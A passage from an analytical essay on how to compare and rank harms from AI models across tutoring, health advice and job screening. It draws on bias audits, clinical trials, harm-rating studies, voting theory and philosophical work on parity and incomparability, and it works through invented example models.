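Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer chatbots may ask better questions. A licensing exam wouldn't show whether they do, because exam scores largely failed to predict how well people did with each chatbot.

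The best evidence about outcomes comes from Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave some of 103 clinicians an AI assistant and followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0 percent of the others. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Six patients died during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths to the AI. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

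Reviewers judged that clinicians with the assistant made better diagnoses and wrote better treatment plans, but treatment failures did not clearly fall. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a change in the quality of advice will change harm to patients by the same amount.

### Résumés that differ only in a name

Auditors of hiring models usually give a model two résumés that differ only in the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way, each on 24,024 pairs, using real American job advertisements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, offered a phone interview to applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black-sounding names. In an earlier field experiment with large American employers, the gap was 1.6 points. Every model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to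 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

The gap understates how often a name changed the decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The name therefore changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, but the gap reflects only the difference of 510. For the later models, the name changed the decision in between 547 and 3,643 pairs. Even a model with no significant gap rejected hundreds of applicants whom it would have accepted under another name. A regulator concerned about group disadvantage will look at the gap, but someone who thinks each such rejection wrongs an individual will want the total.

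In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models about hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 36 planned comparisons between groups and found no reliable differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. When models ranked four candidates, those listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about as much as the largest effect of the candidates' names. An evaluator who always listed the same group first could mistake this order effect for discrimination.

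Their models rated job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients on the same one-to-five scale, but losing a point may delay urgent treatment for a patient, while an applicant may only miss an interview.

These results also don't show that current screening models are fair in general. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with differently worded job advertisements. Wording that stressed assertiveness and drive lowered the scores of female candidates, and subtly exclusionary wording lowered those of non-White candidates. The effect came mainly from stating the candidate's sex or race explicitly, so an audit that changes only names could miss it.

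### Faulty outputs and actual outcomes

The studies measure harm at different stages, from a model's error to a person's loss. None of them followed people for years, so the severity entries below are judgements about the typical harm.

| Study | What it measures | Who bears the harm | How severe and reversible | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Grades after AI access ends | Students | Moderate, and often reversible if someone notices | Outcome |
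| Contractor and Reyes | Test scores a week later | Students who delegate their work | Probably small, and the average student gained | Outcome |
| Wu and colleagues | Cases with potentially severe errors in advice | Patients | Severe, and sometimes irreversible | Faulty output |
| Bean and colleagues | Choice of care in imagined situations | Patients, if people chose this way in real life | From a wasted visit to a missed emergency | Decision |
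| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | Patients | Varies widely | Outcome |
| Gao and colleagues | Interview offers to paired résumés | Applicants | A lost chance, which another job may make up for | Faulty output |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings, decisions and rankings | Applicants, borrowers and patients | From a lost interview to delayed emergency care | Faulty output |

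Health harms cannot be ranked above education harms by comparing the 24.6 percent of cases with potentially severe medical errors to the 17 percent fall in grades. The medical figure counts dangerous answers that no patient received, while the fall in grades is an average loss among real students.

To compare them, an evaluator would first have to estimate how many patients the advice would injure. Suppose a model makes a severe omission in 10 percent of cases, doctors catch 90 percent of these, and a fifth of the rest injure the patient. The omissions then injure 0.2 percent of patients. If doctors caught only half, the omissions would injure 1 percent, five times as many, although the model's benchmark score would be the same.

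The hiring audits have the same gap, because nobody lost a job when a model rejected an invented applicant. Real applicants have sued over screening software. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells such software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Well-being, injustice and severity

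Even with complete data on outcomes, we could not rank these harms without first choosing a covering consideration. Loss of well-being is the most natural choice for comparing harms to different people. It includes a patient's pain and early death, an applicant's lost income, and whatever a student misses later because she did not learn algebra.

A measure of lost well-being, like one of lost earnings, leaves out why the person suffered the loss. An applicant who is denied an interview because of her name may lose no more well-being than one who is denied it because her résumé ranked second, but most people would blame the employer more in the first case.

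Injustice captures this difference. It applies most clearly to the hiring audits, where the two applicants differ only in something irrelevant to the job. It applies less easily to a student who chooses to paste her homework into a chatbot, because nobody has treated her unfairly. That would change if her school gave the tutor with safeguards to its best classes and the ordinary chatbot to hers.

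Injustice would be a very poor measure of overall harm. An honest medical mistake can kill a patient without treating him unfairly, so a ranking by injustice could place his death below a mildly discriminatory question on a form. People who agree to rank by injustice may also disagree about what makes one case worse than another. Gao and colleagues object equally to gaps in favour of either group, but someone else could argue that rejecting Black applicants is worse because it adds to disadvantages they already face.

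In risk assessment, severity means how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong, and assessors usually estimate likelihood separately. Wu and colleagues took their severity levels from World Health Organization definitions and told the physicians to consider only medical harm to the patient, not its cost. This makes ratings of a missed heart attack and an unnecessary drug easier to compare, but a scale limited to medical harm can't rate a student's lost term or a job applicant's unfair rejection.

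Broader scales may mix harm with other considerations. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, assigns each question to one of five levels, drawing on American standards for workplace, disaster and military safety. The level depends on how strictly the law controls the material and on what the user seems to want. Level three includes both a question about how one of the most tightly controlled agents works and an explicit request to turn an unregulated material into a weapon. The shared level may be a sensible guide to how carefully a model should answer, but it does not show that the two answers would do the same damage.

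Severity scales also rate one event at a time. If 10,000 students each scored 50 instead of 60, each would probably count as a minor case. A regulator who dealt only with severe events would never act on these cases, even if the students together lost more than the victims of one serious accident.

### Which pairs have a ranking

The table applies the three considerations to four pairs of harms. It assumes a severity scale broad enough to cover education and employment.

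| Pair of harms | Loss of well-being | Injustice | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man dies after a chatbot mistakes his heart attack for indigestion. A student scores 50 instead of 60. | The death is worse | Little in either | The death is worse |
| A patient has an unnecessary blood test. A child relies on an AI tutor and finishes primary school unable to read. | The child's loss is worse | Depends on how the school treated the child | The child's loss is worse |
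| A student falls 12 weeks behind in algebra. A model rejects an applicant because of her name, and she spends three months in a worse job. | In the same range | The rejection is worse | In the same range |
| The same student's setback. A model rejects an applicant by honest mistake, and he spends three months in a worse job. | In the same range | Little in either | In the same range |

The death is clearly worse than the lower test score, as Chang would expect of a notable and a nominal harm. Large errors in the evidence would not change this ranking. If the trial in Turkey had underestimated the student's loss by half and she had scored 40, her loss would still be much smaller than the man's.

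The example of the child who can't read shows that the panel ranked contexts, not harms. A regulator may still have good reason to send most of its inspectors to clinics, for example if severe harms are more common there, but that is a judgement about how often harms occur.

Whether the applicant's case can be clearly ranked against the student's depends on why she was rejected. If the model rejects her because of her name, anyone who ranks by injustice will judge the rejection worse, but someone who ranks by well-being may still be unable to say which case is. More research on the labour market would not resolve this difference. To produce a single answer, the two evaluators must first decide how much injustice matters relative to well-being.

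When the mistake is honest, injustice no longer helps to rank the two harms. They are in the same range, and reducing the setback from 12 weeks to 11 does not settle which is worse. An evaluator can find out how wide the range is by trying larger changes, such as a setback of one week or one that ends the student's plan to become an engineer.

Some of these pairs would become easier to rank with better data. A study could follow students for another year to see whether they catch up, or ask rejected applicants how long they took to find similar work. If most students recovered within a month, a 12-week setback would no longer be a close match for three months in a worse job. Other pairs might stay hard to rank however much evaluators learned.

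### What raters' agreement and disagreement can show

Researchers have also asked people to rate harms directly. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 requests that a user might make to an AI model, which produced 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from zero, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children.

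People rated requests involving immediate and tangible dangers, such as crime or harm to children, higher than those involving psychological or social harm. If they judged harms in schools and clinics the same way, they would probably rate a missed heart attack above a year of weaker learning. That would be evidence of how people rank harms, but they might underrate a loss because it is gradual and hard to see.

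Raters disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harmfulness. This fits the pairs above, where extreme cases are easy to rank but similar losses are not. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because ratings close to zero or 100 have less room to spread out.

The disagreement does not show that the harms are incomparable. Li, Mire and colleagues told people to place each request between the two examples according to their own values. Two people could both be right if one considered how much damage an answer could do and the other considered whether the user had a legitimate reason to ask.

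Their disagreement also seems to reflect fairly stable differences in how people judge harm, not just carelessness. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings better after seeing examples of that person's own ratings than after seeing the group's averages. Such differences would be expected if people gave different weights to the same features.

The ratings also could not have revealed incomparability if it existed, because every participant had to give every request a number. Someone who thought that two requests could not be ranked had no way to say so. A better test would let people answer that neither harm is worse, then make one of the harms slightly smaller and ask again.

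SciHazard gives more detail on why experts disagree. Three doctoral researchers in the relevant field independently rated each of 173 answers to dangerous scientific questions. They gave separate ratings for overall harm, how workable the instructions were, and how much the instructions added to public knowledge. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one for perfect agreement and about zero when agreement is no better than chance.

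| What the experts rated | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Overall harm | 0.568 |
| How workable the instructions were | 0.811 |
| How much the answer added to public knowledge | 0.768 |
| Composite calculated from the separate ratings | 0.832 |

Li, Xiong and colleagues think the overall ratings differed because experts gave different weights to the two dimensions without saying so. For example, one answer might contain complete instructions for something fairly minor, while another might describe a terrible weapon but leave out essential steps. Experts could agree on these descriptions and still disagree about which answer is worse. Each expert would still have ranked the two answers, so this explanation doesn't support incomparability.

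The experts' composite scores agree partly because the formula applies the same weights and, for each question, the same severity level to every expert's ratings. It gives the two ratings equal weight, even if an expert thinks that one matters far more, and multiplies their sum by the severity level, which a committee of AI models had usually assigned in advance. The high agreement on the composite therefore doesn't show that the experts had found a common unit of harm either.

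The NOHARM ratings have the same limit. The three physicians' scores fell within a three-point band on a nine-point scale for 95.5 percent of the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate. The physicians strongly agreed about which errors are worse, but their ratings don't measure how much worse. To calculate an overall score, Wu and colleagues counted a moderate error as eight mild ones and a severe error as 24. They chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the models. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it is not evidence that 24 patients with mild harms have together lost as much as one patient with a severe harm.

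## Ranking whole models when the weights are disputed or missing

Anyone comparing whole models can check, as Wu and colleagues did, whether changing the weights changes the ranking. Two models that keep their order under every weight a reasonable person might choose can be ranked without finding the right weight. If they change places, the published total depends on someone's choice of weight as well as on the evidence.

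### Four models and one disputed weight

The invented models A to D show both results. Suppose a city uses its AI supplier equally for tutoring, health questions and job screening. Its officials agree that one wrongful rejection counts as much as ten students who learn less, but they disagree about delays in care. Some would count one delay as much as 100 such students, others as much as 200, and the rest fall somewhere in between. With a weight of 1 for education, 10 for employment and w for health, the totals for models A and B are:

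A = 300 + 10 × 20 + 2w = 500 + 2w

B = 100 + 10 × 25 + 3w = 350 + 3w

Lower totals are better.

| Model | Education | Health | Employment | Total if w = 100 | Total if w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 2 | 20 | 700 | 900 |
| B | 100 | 3 | 25 | 650 | 950 |
| C | 320 | 4 | 30 | 1,020 | 1,420 |
| D | 100 | 30 | 25 | 3,350 | 6,350 |

Model B has the lower total at a weight of 100, and model A does at a weight of 200. They tie at 800 when the weight is 150. Two officials who agree on all the facts could therefore rank the models in opposite order if they use different weights.

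The officials can still agree about the other models. Model C is worse than A and B under any positive weights, because its rate is higher in all three contexts. Model D matches B except in health, where it is far worse. Model D spares 200 students a loss of learning compared with A, but its total is higher than A's whenever one delay counts for more than about 5.4 of these losses, and higher than C's whenever one delay counts for more than about 10.4. Every official therefore ranks A and B above C, and C above D. This partial ranking leaves only A and B unordered.

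One model ranks above another if its total is lower at every weight in the range. Such rankings are always consistent, because if A's total is lower than C's at every weight, and C's is lower than D's, then A's must be lower than D's too. The officials only need to check the two ends of the range. Each total rises in a straight line as the weight w rises, so two different lines cross at most once, and a model that is lower at both ends is lower everywhere in between.

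If the officials also disagreed about wrongful rejections, they would have to check each combination of the highest and lowest weights. Compared with A, B spares 200 students a loss of learning but leads to one more delay and five more wrongful rejections. If a delay has weight w and a rejection has weight m, A is better when w + 5m is more than 200. B is therefore better when w is 100 and m is 5, but A is better when w is 200 and m is 20.

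How many pairs of models can be ranked depends on how far people agree on the weights. If they accept no weights, they can rely only on dominance, which settles three of the six pairs: A over C, B over C and B over D. The range from 100 to 200 settles five. If the range were widened to 10 to 700, the officials would lose only the order of C and D, because at a weight of 10 model D totals 650 and model C totals 660.

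### Why neither a number nor an interval is enough

Giving each model a single score always produces a complete ranking, so a publisher who does this can't leave A and B unordered. Equal scores might seem like a fair way to report that the officials can't choose between them.

Suppose the developer improves A so that it sets back 295 students instead of 300. Its total falls by five points at every weight, to 495 + 2w. B still has the lower total at a weight of 100 (650 against 695), and A still has the lower total at a weight of 200 (895 against 950). The weight at which they tie has only moved from 150 to 145. If A and B had started with equal scores, the publisher would now have to rank A above B, and the officials who chose a weight of 100 would rightly object.

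This is the pattern in the small improvement argument. A larger improvement does settle the comparison, because A ranks better than B at every weight in the range once it sets back fewer than 250 students. The range of weights reproduces the pattern but doesn't explain it. Chang could say that A and B are on a par, Raz that they are incomparable, and Broome that "more harmful" is vague, but a single score can't represent any of these possibilities.

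The publisher might instead report an interval for each model, such as 700 to 900 for A and 650 to 950 for B. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang examines a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Joshua Gert, under which one thing is better than another only if its whole interval lies on the better side of the other's. Chang objects that this rule cannot represent small improvements. A new version of B would be better than the current one only if its whole interval were below 650. That interval would also be below A's, so any improvement to B, however slight, would make it better than A.

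Chang then shows that, given some plausible assumptions, only one rule for intervals leaves room for parity. Applied to harm totals, it ranks one model above another if at least one end of its interval is lower and neither is higher. Two models are equally good if their intervals are identical, and on a par if one interval lies strictly inside the other. This rule handles the example well. The intervals for A and the improved A both lie inside B's, so both models are on a par with B. The improved A, whose interval runs from 695 to 895, still ranks above the original.

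But the rule fails with three things that are on a par. Their intervals must be nested, so anything better than both the widest and the narrowest is also better than the one in the middle. Chang offers a counterexample in which apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for tastiness. A mixture of apple and orange may be better than either ingredient but not better than pineapple juice, and the same may be true of the other two mixtures, each compared with the remaining juice. No arrangement of nested intervals allows all three results. Chang concludes that intervals cannot represent parity, and that the same conditions arguably rule them out for incomparability.

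A set of complete rankings can represent the juices. Three tasters might each have a different favourite juice. All prefer any mixture to either of its ingredients, but each prefers her favourite juice to the mixture that leaves it out. If one drink counts as better only when all three tasters prefer it, the result is Chang's pattern. The city's officials should therefore keep the totals at each weight, because the highest and lowest totals alone may not be enough to compare the models.

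### How much people use each model

The totals so far assume equal use in each context. In practice, an evaluator needs two kinds of weight. A value weight represents how bad one case of harm is compared with another. An exposure weight represents how much people use the model in a given context. The total for a city is the sum, over the three contexts, of

amount of use × rate of harm × value weight.

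A change in use can reverse the ranking of two models even if views on how bad a delay is stay the same. At a health weight of 100 and equal use, A totals 700 and B totals 650. If residents ask three times as many health questions and nothing else changes, A totals 300 + 600 + 200 = 1,100 and B totals 100 + 900 + 250 = 1,250, so A is now better.

Accounting for the amount of use can even end the officials' dispute. The table gives totals for health weights from 100 to 200, with use measured in units of 100,000.

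| Tutoring sessions | Health questions | Job screenings | Model A | Model B | Lower at every weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 700 to 900 | 650 to 950 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 750 to 1,050 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1,100 to 1,700 | 1,250 to 2,150 | A |

A city with many students should choose B and a city with many patients should choose A, whichever official is right about delays in care. The intervals for A and B overlap in every row, so someone who saw only the intervals might think the choice was still in dispute.

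The officials can learn how people use a model by counting requests, but they can't learn how bad a delay is that way. A publisher should therefore report usage weights and value weights separately. If it reports only a combined health weight of 300, a reader can't tell whether the publisher thinks a delay is very bad or expects people to ask many health questions. A hospital that uses a model only for health questions can prefer A to B without any value weights if the delays are similar, since A causes two delays for every three that B causes.

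Some of the partial ranking also depends on the mix of uses. Model C remains worse than A and B whatever the mix. But if a school district had 15 tutoring sessions for every health question and every job screening, D would be better than A at a health weight of 100, with a total of 4,750 against 4,900. A would still be better at a weight of 200, so the officials could no longer agree that A is better than D. These totals also assume that rates of harm stay the same as use grows, which may be false if new users ask harder questions or have less access to doctors.

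One ranking for everybody can serve a large minority badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) examines LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. LMArena converts their votes into a quality score for each model. Suppose 60 percent of users rank six models from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. The leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, which are the three models the minority likes least. In another example, the votes on every pair of models are the same as in the first, so the quality scores are also the same, but each user's favourite is among the top three.

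Haghtalab and colleagues propose a leaderboard on which no large group of users prefers an excluded model to all those at the top. For a top three, such a group should ideally be no larger than a third of users, so in the first example they would move f up. LMArena shows two models as tied when the confidence intervals of their scores overlap, but those intervals reflect the limited number of votes. More votes would narrow the intervals even if users still disagreed.

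These votes measure preferences, and users may like an answer that harms them. Still, a harm total based on average national use has a similar weakness, because average use may not match use in a school or a hospital.

### What dominance requires

Dominance seems the safest part of the ranking because it needs no weights, but it needs a complete list of what matters. Chang has argued that improving something in one respect can make it worse overall. For example, a murder-mystery epilogue might add literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* and still spoil the novel. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, reply that if the epilogue upsets the book's balance, then balance is one of the respects in which the new version is worse.

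Their reply works well for harm profiles. Model A wrongly rejects 20 applicants and model C wrongly rejects 30. If all of A's victims were women and C's were half women and half men, someone concerned about discrimination could deny that A was better in every respect. An evaluator should then add a column for discrimination rather than give up dominance, and A would no longer dominate C.

One model dominates another if it "does no worse" on any kind of harm and better on at least one. "No worse" means the same as "at least as good" if, for any two harms of the same kind, one is worse or they are equal. If some are on a par or incomparable, the two phrases differ in meaning, and the definition can lead to a contradiction.

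Hedden and Muñoz show this with three people's careers, and the same structure works for harms. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, affect the same three students. For each student, falling a term behind in French is neither worse than, less bad than, nor equally as bad as falling 11 or 12 weeks behind in algebra.

| Student | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A term behind in French | 11 weeks behind in algebra | 12 weeks behind in algebra |
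| Ben | 12 weeks behind in algebra | A term behind in French | 11 weeks behind in algebra |
| Cleo | 11 weeks behind in algebra | 12 weeks behind in algebra | A term behind in French |

Model X is better than Y for Cleo and no worse for Ana or Ben. Model Y is better than Z for Ana and no worse for the others, and Z is better than X for Ben and no worse for the others. If being better for one person and no worse for the others made a model better overall, X would be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. This cycle is hard to believe, especially since each model causes the same three setbacks.

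In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden (2024) calls the principle behind this cycle Super-Strong Pareto and finds it in the work of many famous philosophers and economists. He argues that Broome's collapsing argument against parity relies on the same reasoning and so begs the question. Hedden keeps the weaker Strong Pareto, which requires a thing to be at least as good in every respect and better in one. A French setback that is merely "no worse" than an algebra setback does not meet this requirement, so none of the three models dominates another.

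For harm profiles, then, "does no worse" has to mean "does less harm or exactly as much". Model A meets this condition against C if the cases in each column are similar. It might not if A's two delays in care were fatal and C's four delays each lasted two days.

Whole situations may be unranked even when each person's losses can be ranked completely. *Pareto for the People* (Lederman 2025), a talk based on joint work with Jeremy Goodman, announces an argument for this conclusion that starts from a particular understanding of moral impartiality. If the argument succeeds, an evaluator who could rank every possible loss to every student, patient and applicant might still be unable to rank two models.

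### Letting the metrics vote

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights might count each measure as one vote. Model A beats B by two to one, because it does better in health and employment. This method needs no exchange rate between the measures, but it ignores how large the differences are. Model D beats C by two to one, even though D delays care for 26 more patients per 100,000 health questions and all the officials ranked C above D.

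Voting may also fail to produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues, whose paper appeared in February 2026, studied results for 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, as recorded by the evaluation project HELM. In formal logic, three measures ranked three of the models as follows:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
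| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity of the output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The three models have a clear order on each measure, but picking the winner of each pair by a majority of measures produces a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785.

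Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions that he placed on any rule for combining rankings. In terms of benchmarks, they are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the measures.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
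- If every measure puts one model above another, so does the rule.
- No single measure dictates the result whatever the others show.
- The order of two models depends only on how the measures rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three models and two measures. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) strengthens this result by showing that if a rule meets the conditions other than transitivity, some combination of rankings produces a cycle through every model. A rule comparing ten models could therefore place all ten in one cycle, which wouldn't show which is best or worst.

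Many benchmarks avoid cycles by averaging each model's ranks, but then the order of two models can depend on a third. For high school world history, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models and averaged their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus moved down the speed ranking. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5.

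They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects and majority cycles in 51. The second figure makes cycles sound more common than they are, because the researchers searched every set of three measures from a list of six and counted a subject if they found even one cycle. Across 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 percent, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings.

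They also identify three conditions that rule out cycles, although the first two guarantee this only for an odd number of measures:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models can stand in a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure has one favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings:** in any set of models, there is a group that every measure puts entirely above or entirely below the rest.
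- **Nearly identical rankings:** any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

These conditions hold most often when the measures assess almost the same thing. With three measures of accuracy, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so in 80.84 percent of cases. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other or, if there is none, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. A buyer can use that group as a shortlist. In another collection of 80 datasets, 40 had a complete ranking, 21 more had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

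None of these measures concerns harm, so the results don't show how often rankings by harm would form cycles. Harms to students, patients and applicants have less in common than three ways of marking the same exam answers, so there is reason to test for cycles before publishing a ranking based on votes. Even a consistent majority ranking would treat a difference of one delay the same as a difference of 26.

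### Why Arrow's problem is not incomparability

Arrow's theorem and incomparability can both prevent a complete ranking, but for different reasons. Arrow assumes that every voter can rank all the alternatives. The problem arises in combining their rankings without knowing how strong each preference is or how one voter's preferences compare with another's. If two harms are incomparable, even a single well-informed person cannot rank them.

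Either problem can occur without the other. The measures in the formal logic example have complete rankings, and they would still form a cycle even if an expert knew exactly how much accuracy was worth a second of waiting, though the expert could escape the cycle by using the size of the differences. Conversely, Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives, but even two can be incomparable. With only A and B, a majority of contexts can rank A above B without creating a cycle, but that vote can't show that A does less harm overall.

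The theorem still applies when we combine the different respects in which one thing can be good or bad. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, compare combining the dimensions of an adjective with combining people's preferences. "Harmful" would be such an adjective, and learning, health and fair treatment would take the place of voters. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* extends Arrow's framework to several dimensions of each person's welfare, and finds that acceptable methods exist only if welfare is measurable and comparable in certain ways, including across dimensions. The city's value weights provide such a comparison across dimensions. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* shows that without one, a single dimension may dominate all the others under conditions like Arrow's, even if people's preferences within each dimension are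 single-peaked.

Harm profiles also mix ratio scales, such as counts of delays, with ordinal severity labels. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe two ways to combine such scales. An evaluator could keep only the order of the counts, which loses information, or turn the labels into numbers, which is arbitrary. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to show that no acceptable method exists. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits aggregation, but they don't recommend a particular method.

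An evaluator can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by not requiring a complete ranking. Ranking by dominance alone meets all of Arrow's other conditions and leaves A and B unordered.

### Programs that optimise

A program that makes decisions by minimising a total has the same limits as a published score. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Bryce Goodman applied Chang's theory of parity to machine learning. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts a model to improve its result on an objective function, which reduces success or failure to one number. Goodman argues that such a function can't represent options that are on a par, so a machine trained to learn a person's values as a single function will misrepresent them. He thinks some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit themselves to one.

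Wang develops the argument in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026, that focuses more on how programs handle several objectives. Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, which covers both parity and incomparability as defined here. A program that adds up weighted objectives can never find such a pair.

The main alternative is to list every option that no other option dominates. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives very sick patients fairer access, but it increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers eliminated the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

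Such a list is useful, but it doesn't identify which choices are hard. Wang imagines a choice between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other. One shopper may prefer the first, another may find them equally good, and a third may be unable to rank them even after a small improvement to one bundle, but the list is the same for all three. Neither A nor D dominates the other either, yet every official in the city with equal use would choose A.

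A program's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of a hard choice. If it gives each of two options a probability of 50 percent, it may lack information, or the options may be equally good. A program also can't reliably learn how much weight the city gives to health from what the city buys, because officials who can't rank two models still have to buy one.

Wang and Goodman are right about programs that use one fixed total. Goodman's conclusion that AI has hard limits is too strong if it means that no program could detect these cases. Wang suggests using a set of reward models with slightly different weights, which works like the officials' range. Models with health weights of 100 and 200 would both rank A above D but would rank A and B differently, even after the small improvement to A.

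What such a program detects depends on the weights someone gives it. If its designers allowed only health weights from 100 to 140, every reward model would rank B above A, and the program would not pause for human input. An official who thinks one delay counts as much as 200 students would have to notice the missing weights herself.

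## Whether a justified decision needs a complete ranking

Two officials may have to buy one model for their city even if one thinks a delay in care counts as much as 200 students learning less and the other thinks it counts as much as 100. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can justify such a choice when the options have no ranking.

### Standards for a justified choice

Under a standard called optimization, we can justify choosing an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Suppose neither model A nor model B is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Then neither is at least as good as the other, so by this standard we cannot justify choosing either.

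In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) requires only that a justified choice be maximal, meaning that no alternative is better. In his example, Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as well as anyone can and still be unable to rank the two disasters. Many people would say that the thousand lives plainly matter more, but Sen's standard doesn't depend on this example. If two options are unranked against each other and both are better than all the others, we may choose either.

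Sen also retells the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so Sen says the ass died for the cause of "optimal choice". A developer that cannot rank models A and B is in a similar position if people now use model C, which is worse than both, because waiting would leave them with C. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) likewise conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that arguments like Raz's about the two careers need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

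Chang's standard, comparativism, requires some positive relation between the options, and parity counts as one. Chang says that when options are equally good, we "pick" one, and our reasons support picking either. When they are incomparable, our reasons have run out and we merely "plump" for one.

Chang suspects that Sen's standard seems plausible because it works in narrower fields such as law. The law doesn't regulate how often people brush their teeth, so brushing two or three times a day is legal by default. But practical reason covers everything we do intentionally, so Chang thinks no choice can be justified by default. Sen could reply that Ashraf's choice isn't justified by default, because Ashraf has good reasons to prefer either disaster to the destruction of all Iraq. Chang can accept those reasons and still deny that they support one disaster over the other.

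Raz thinks that reasons make several options eligible and the will then chooses among them. According to Elson's reconstruction in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Raz argues that only our desires could rank most of the options that reasons leave unranked, and that desires do not provide reasons. Elson replies that if hard comparisons are vague, the will may play a much smaller role.

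| Standard | A and B are on a par | A and B are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Nobody can justify choosing either | Nobody can justify choosing either |
| Sen's maximization | Either choice is justified | Either choice is justified |
| Chang's comparativism | Either choice is justified | Nobody can justify choosing one over the other |
| Raz's view | Raz would call them incomparable | Both are eligible, and the will chooses |

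If "more harmful" is vague, one of the models may be the right choice even though it is indeterminate which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions satisficing, the view that we may sometimes choose an option simply because it is good enough, even if a better one is available.

### A school, a developer and a regulator

A school that wants only a tutor can ignore the dispute over A and B. Model B sets back 100 students per 100,000 sessions and model A sets back 300, so B is better for the school. Model D also sets back 100, so the school can pick either B or D even under optimization. The school would need the other columns only if its students also asked the tutor about their health.

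A developer that serves all three contexts might avoid choosing between the models by offering B for tutoring and A for health questions and job screening. Together they would set back 100 students, delay care for two patients and wrongly reject 20 applicants, which is better than either model alone. But this works only if the developer can control which model handles each request.

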